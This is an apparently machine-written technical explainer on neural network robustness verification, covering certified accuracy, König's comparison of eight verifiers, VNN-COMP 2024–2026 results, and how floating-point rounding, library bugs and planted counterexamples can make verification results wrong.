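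CNN-7's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points higher than its wider version's. But the wider network's interval contains CNN-7's, so we can't tell from these figures which network is more robust. If every timeout is on a correctly classified image, the verifier found adversarial examples for 10.92% of the test images on CNN-7 and 10.76% on the wider network. In that case, the gap in certified accuracy comes almost entirely from the verifier timing out on more images with the wider network.

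If the same share of timed-out images is robust on both networks, the wider network is more robust when that share exceeds 74%. Tjeng's group resolved 500 disputed CIFAR-10 images at this radius and found that 68% were robust, but the share was over 99% on one of the MNIST networks in *Beta-CROWN*. Neither figure reliably applies to the two networks compared here, so it is still unclear which is more robust.

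At 8/255 the two intervals overlap by only 0.43 points. CNN-7 is probably the more robust network there, since the wider network could match it only if at least 89 of its own 132 timed-out images were robust and few of CNN-7's were.

On the wider network at 2/255, the 1,433 cases that timed out took about 400 hours of verification time, or nearly 17 days if run one after another. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for research on certified training, because a better network is of limited use to anyone without the compute to verify it.

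Methods can also rank differently by accuracy under attack than by certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, a method in which the student copies the teacher's internal features, using the same teacher and verifier for both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and AD-CERT's range falls inside CC-DIST's, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

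### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

All of those certified accuracies come from one verifier, and other tools might improve on them. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from public repositories. These include networks with ordinary, adversarial and certified training, and 25 for each dataset use only ReLUs and no max pooling. König used 100 images per network and concentrated on ε = 0.012, about 3/255. König, Bosman and colleagues had chosen this radius in an earlier study of the five CPU verifiers, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, because it was the median of values in the literature.

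Each verifier ran with its default settings and had an hour per case. The CPU tools used one core of an Intel Xeon and 3 GB of memory, and the GPU tools used a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year. The table shows how many cases each verifier solved on the ReLU networks, either by a proof or by an adversarial example. The numbers in brackets show how many of those cases no other tool on the same type of hardware solved.

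| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 (23) | 307 (0) |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 (20) | 400 (0) |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 (26) | 915 (119) |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 (18) | 76 (8) |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 (16) | 841 (31) |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 (8) | 2,332 (250) |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 (0) | 1,828 (7) |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 (18) | 1,639 (20) |

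König's main finding is that the leading tools solve different cases. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST cases, but the other two GPU tools together solved all of those and 61 more. Combining tools helps even without extra computation. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST cases, while VeriNet alone solved 1,799 with the full hour. On CIFAR-10, splitting the hour between Neurify and VeriNet solved 963 cases, while Neurify alone solved 915.

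Part of this difference reflects software compatibility more than the algorithms themselves. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it requires images in a different array format. BaDNB left 1,312 MNIST cases unsolved, which König attributes to unsupported network structures and unspecified technical errors. On CIFAR-10, most of the CPU tools' failures were errors of this kind rather than timeouts. Users who run these programs with default settings will have the same problems, so the counts are useful in practice, but they understate what each method could do on a network it can read.

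The CIFAR-10 column also contains very few proofs. At least one GPU tool solved 2,364 cases, of which 2,262 ended in an adversarial example and 102 in a proof. The networks may misclassify many of the images with adversarial examples even without any perturbation. On the only CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, MN-BaB reported failures on 64 of 100 images at ε = 0.012, each in under a hundredth of a second. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04 it reported 576 failures, exactly nine times as many, as expected if the same 64 images failed at every radius. On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved cases were proofs, so that column is a much better test of verification.

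Longer time limits added little for α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool. To compare the two kinds of hardware at equal cloud prices, König cut the GPU tools' limit by a factor of 46.9, from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN then solved 2,245 MNIST cases instead of 2,247. The shorter limit affected BaDNB more, and it solved 2,217 CIFAR-10 cases instead of 2,332.

### Marabou's results

At ε = 0.012, Marabou solved 40% of the MNIST cases on ReLU networks and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. It was the only CPU tool in the study that could handle max pooling, but it solved only 5 of the 400 MNIST cases with max pooling and none of the 100 on CIFAR-10. It also accepts networks that use the smooth sigmoid function in place of ReLU, but solved none of those 1,200 cases. These results may not reflect the speed of Marabou 2.0. König published them after that version appeared, but ran Marabou through DNNV,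 a common interface for several verifiers.

Marabou did better at larger radii. Over all nine radii, it solved 9,457 of 22,500 MNIST cases on ReLU networks, half as many as α,β-CROWN. But when König compared all eight tools with equal compute, Marabou solved 44% of the cases that only one tool could solve, the largest share of any tool. Its share was 61% when counting only proofs.

This result needs some caution. Some verifiers do not return counterexamples by default, so König counted their cases as robust, but did not name the verifiers. Marabou's total includes 9,290 cases in the robust category. It would be surprising if a single CPU core had proved so many that the GPU tools could not. Rerunning those cases with Marabou's proof output switched on would show how many it actually proved robust.

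König's analysis of the 2022 competition gives separate evidence that Marabou can complement faster tools. On the benchmarks with convolutional and residual networks, Marabou solved 122 cases, including 36 that no other tool solved. α,β-CROWN solved 312, including 15 that no other tool solved. No other GPU tool in the competition performed nearly as well as α,β-CROWN. König attributes this difference from the 79-network study mainly to the competition's smaller and less varied set of networks. Tuning is another plausible reason, since competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance and König used the default settings.

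### The competition standings

Marabou last entered VNN-COMP in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it third of eight tools, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not include Marabou among its seven tools, and it was not among the 13 in 2026 either. A tool takes part only if a team submits it, so Marabou's absence doesn't show how well it performs now.

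The table shows the overall scores for the regular track in 2026. The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that, so the maximum is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Cases solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
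| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points. Vibecheck came close in both tracks. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and combined bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

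GPUs have become standard in the competition. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran without GPUs. In 2026, the top eight all used machines with GPUs, and the three CPU-only entrants finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. PyRAT moved to a GPU machine between 2025 and 2026 and stayed in third place.

The scores are at best a rough guide to choosing a verifier for MNIST or CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the benchmarks cover other tasks, such as aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and malware detection. All benchmarks count equally, so a case in the smallest benchmark, which has 12 cases, can be worth 90 times as much as a case in the largest, which has 1,080. Tools also lose points on every benchmark they skip. Bright, which entered 11 benchmarks, solved more cases than NNV, which entered 19, but finished two places lower.

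## Can a verified result or a reported adversarial example be wrong?

Verified results and reported adversarial examples can both be wrong, but a false proof is much harder to detect than a false adversarial example. Errors come mainly from mistakes in the verifier's algorithm or code, rounding in its arithmetic, and slight differences between the scores it analysed and those computed by the program that runs the network. On ordinary networks, rounding should matter only for images whose smallest margin is almost exactly zero, but a programming mistake can produce false proofs for a whole type of network.

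### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Verifiers are meant to prove properties of exact real arithmetic, but computers store most numbers approximately. Single precision, the usual format for running networks, keeps about seven significant digits, and double precision keeps about 16. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216. Suppose this expression is an incorrect class's score and the correct class scores 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the correct class's margin is −0.5, but a single-precision verifier that ignores rounding would compute 0.5 and report a proof of robustness.

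Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can be wrong about the program in use. With c = 2.00000001, the two-input example network has a smallest margin of c − 2, or 0.00000001, so it is robust. But a single-precision program rounds c to 2 and computes a margin of 0 at (1, 1), which counts as an error. The proof holds for the real-number network, yet (1, 1) is a valid adversarial example for the program.

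### What running the network can check

Running the network once on a reported adversarial example can confirm it. A claim of robustness covers every input in the region, so it cannot be confirmed by running the network, however many inputs are tried, and a false claim can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers at the 2023 competition, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found the claims unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

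Similarly, the 2026 competition would probably not have exposed a false proof on its vision-transformer benchmark. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every case with an adversarial example that PGD could find, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

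### Rounding errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for adversarial examples in regions that the complete verifier MIPVerify had verified as robust. MIPVerify uses the Gurobi optimiser in double precision. The networks were small, adversarially trained convolutional networks that ran in single precision, with five methods of computing convolutions.

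The pair started from 32 test images per dataset that MIPVerify had proved robust, at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, aiming to get so close to the limit that a further brightness change of less than 0.0000001 would change the result. Then they used the verifier to find an allowed input with almost the smallest possible margin. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to patches of that input, keeping each change that lowered the margin the program computed. Changes this small can shift the scores through rounding alone, without switching any ReLU on or off.

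| Method of computing convolutions | MNIST, successes out of 32 | CIFAR-10, successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 used Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The search failed when the starting margin was too large for rounding to overcome, often because the verifier had timed out before finding a better starting point. It always succeeded when the starting margin was below 0.00000083.

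These results prove that MIPVerify's claims can be false for the program in use, but not that its certified accuracies are noticeably wrong, because every successful attack used a darkened image chosen to lie on the edge of robustness. As a rough estimate for an ordinary test set, if rounding moved every critical radius by 0.000001, the certified accuracy of the MNIST network called net would change by about 0.002 points, or less than one image in 10,000, since its share of robust images falls by about 1.8 points for every 0.001 of radius.

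CROWN's looser bounds protected it from this attack. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, all of which MIPVerify had accepted. In the example network, CROWN proves robustness only when c exceeds 3, where the true smallest margin is more than 1, far larger than any likely rounding error. A complete verifier can accept any c above 2, even if the margin is close to zero.

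Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from CROWN by designing the network themselves. Their network has two scores, a constant 0.0000001 and the output of a neuron that is always zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN therefore verifies that the constant is always the higher score. When the network runs, however, rounding can push the neuron's output above the constant. They found adversarial examples of this kind for all five methods of computing convolutions. An attacker could also multiply the scores by ten million near the end of the network to make them look normal.

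*No Soundness in the Real World* explains that Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked a complete verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Carefully rounded bound propagation does not have this weakness.

### Networks that change when deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Hardware and software libraries use different orders, and a parallel computation may change the order from one run to the next.

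An attacker who knows where a network will run can exploit this. For example, let d be the result of that sum and add 10(d − 1) to the margin. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the extra term is zero and a verifier can prove the network robust. On a machine that adds in the other order, d is 0 and every margin falls by 10. The three researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

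This attack requires control over the weights and knowledge of the machine. It matters most to anyone using a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. It casts less doubt on certified accuracy that researchers measured on a network they trained themselves, since nothing in ordinary training favors such a detector. Running PGD on the deployed program at least tests the arithmetic that program uses.

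### Safety margins and outward rounding

A simple precaution is to prove something stronger than the claim, either by verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, or by accepting a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds some threshold. On ordinary networks this probably removes most borderline errors. Jia and Rinard object that it gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown how large the verifier's error can be, and because an attacker can rescale the scores until any fixed threshold is too small.

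Outward rounding gives a stronger guarantee. After every operation, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its intervals always contain the exact result. In the earlier example, it would bound 16,777,216 + 1 by the two nearest single-precision numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. It would then bound the final result by 0 and 2, an interval that contains the correct value of 1.

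The guarantee covers the real-number network, but not necessarily the deployed one. If the verifier adds in the other order, every step is exact and its interval contains only 1, yet a program using the first order returns 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic also covers the floating-point result if the verifier evaluates the orders that produce the smallest and largest values. Finding those orders for a whole network is much harder than computing one set of bounds. Developers can at least state the conditions under which their tools' guarantees hold. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness for its computations on a CPU, although the tool can also use a GPU.

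An exact solver would use fractions to avoid rounding in the search. But the verifier would also have to compute every neuron's bounds exactly, and the proof would apply only to a program that ran the network exactly. Jia and Rinard know of no deep-learning library that runs networks exactly, and they expect exact solving to be too slow.

They also suggest making the network's numbers coarser. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, so each exact result is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computing error is at most E and s₀s₁ exceeds 2E, rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. For example, with a spacing of 0.001 and an error of at most 0.0004, if the computed result is 0.5304, the exact value must be 0.530. The verifier and the deployed program then agree exactly. But this requires a different kind of network, and researchers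 know less about how to train and verify such networks robustly.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

In its proof mode, Marabou outputs a proof that a user can check with a simpler program instead of trusting the verifier's code. Wu and colleagues base these proofs on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them is an obvious contradiction. The proof records these weights for each subcase that Marabou rules out.

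In proof mode, Marabou has to update the weights as it tightens bounds, store a new part of the proof at every split and run the checker at the end. It also can't use its parallel modes, and on a machine with many processors that could add more time than these extra steps. Proofs can also be very large. The collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified needed about 37,000 splits on average for one property, and a proof tree with that many splits has about as many leaves, each with its own contradiction to check.

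Such a proof protects against mistakes in the search, but its conclusion still depends on the constraints the verifier was given. If Marabou parsed a layer of the network incorrectly, the checker could confirm a valid proof about the wrong network. Rounding in the checker could also introduce errors, and in 2024 researchers were still developing a formally verified checker with precise arithmetic. A valid proof about real-number arithmetic also does not establish what the deployed program will do.

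Proof checking works only for verifiers that produce proofs, which the competition doesn't require of most tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Developers can also look for mistakes with less demanding tests. ACT, for instance, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that each result lies within the computed bounds. A result outside them exposes an error, but passing the test doesn't show that the bounds hold for inputs it didn't sample.

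### Hiding counterexamples on purpose

Catching false proofs directly requires hard cases with known answers. Zhou's group built SoundnessBench by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. If a verifier claims to have proved a region robust and that region contains one of these planted counterexamples, the claim is false.

Each input is an artificial set of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels chosen at random, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For ten inputs per network, the group chose a planted point by moving every number up or down by at least 98% of ε, which puts the point near a corner of the allowed region. Another ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every proof was false.

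Training combines the usual adversarial training loss with a loss that pushes the wrong class's score at the planted point above the true class's, with a target margin of 0.01. A larger margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find. The two losses conflict, and training on new PGD inputs can undo progress on earlier ones, so the network keeps training on the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data. In a test that used only the newest perturbations, none of the counterexamples stayed hidden.

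After training, the group attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. It kept a planted counterexample only if all these attacks failed in its region, which left 206 of the 260 it had planted in 26 networks. In two networks that the group examined more closely, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified input was only 0.00026 and 0.00073, so a fixed-step attack can easily jump over the misclassified area.

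Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The table shows how many false proofs each produced on the three types of network where at least one verifier failed.

| Verifier | Average pooling, 20 planted | Tanh, 18 planted | Vision transformers, 20 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
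| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across its input and averages the values inside the window. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Two verifiers that share a library can therefore agree on a false result. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool worked with part of Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

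No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling. This is mildly reassuring, because most MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons use these types. But the test can miss serious mistakes. When the group deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT discard new subcases at random, no false proof appeared until the tools were discarding at least 38% of them. A false proof appears only if the verifier proves all the remaining subcases within the time limit, and on these networks it often can't.

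### The 2026 version

The 2026 competition used a new SoundnessBench set with two networks and 60 cases, some of them with planted counterexamples.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for counterexamples, falsified no case. α,β-CROWN falsified 45 but lost first place on this benchmark because of a single penalty. Its 59 accepted answers would have earned 590 points without the penalty, but it finished with 440, behind Vibecheck's 530. The α,β-CROWN team knew the benchmark's design well because it had proposed the benchmark, but Vibecheck's 39 counterexamples show that another team's tool could also find most of them.

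On these cases, PGD missed every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found, but this doesn't measure how often PGD misses adversarial examples on ordinary networks. SoundnessBench trained its networks to resist PGD and chose counterexamples that PGD would struggle to find, so the high miss rate is by design. Measuring the ordinary rate requires a fair sample of test images and a verifier that can determine whether each one has an adversarial example. The exact MNIST results from Tjeng and colleagues come much closer to meeting those requirements. SoundnessBench does show that a region can contain an adversarial example even after millions of PGD steps have failed to find one.

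### When does a counterexample count?

Checking a borderline counterexample requires rules about rounding. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small amount. This tolerance enlarged the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove robustness in the original region while another received credit for a counterexample outside that region.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each input that a tool submitted on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored any scores the tool had reported. If the computed scores also met the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample was correct. If the scores missed those conditions by no more than 0.0001, the organisers classed it as "correct with tolerance". These answers earned full points, but the organisers could not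 use them to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

The example network with c = 2.00005 has a smallest margin of 0.00005, so it is robust. Under the rule, a tool that proves robustness would earn full points, but so would a tool that submits (1, 1) as a counterexample, because the margin there is within the tolerance. A tool that submits (1.00005, 1) would have its answer rejected because that input lies outside the allowed square, even though the margin there is negative.

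The rule keeps a tool from losing 150 points over a small rounding difference, but it sometimes rewards two contradictory answers. How lenient the tolerance is also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Dividing every score by 10,000 would turn a margin of 0.5 into 0.00005, and even the unperturbed image could then count as a counterexample within tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed setup makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

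### What the penalties include

The competition's totals for incorrect results include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools have at least one incorrect result in the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
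| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's 955 penalties make up 84% of the total, but most of them probably did not come from false proofs. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission. The results on safenlp_2024, a benchmark of text classifiers, fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 cases there, while Agate had 661 penalties and no accepted counterexamples.

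NeuralSAT's total is harder to interpret. It received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same benchmark, where α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 390 accepted proofs, so at most 28 of these penalties can be on robust cases, and at least 58 must be on cases with a real counterexample. For each of the latter, NeuralSAT either claimed a false proof or submitted an invalid counterexample, but the totals don't show which. The same applies to α,β-CROWN's penalty on SoundnessBench.

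A tool with no recorded wrong answers may still be unsound, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool submits a valid counterexample. SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as unsound, received credit for nine proofs on a benchmark of image-generating networks, more than any other tool. An accepted answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "robust" gains points on average whenever the chance of a refutation is below one in 16. That chance is smallest on the hardest cases, where other tools are least likely to find a counterexample.
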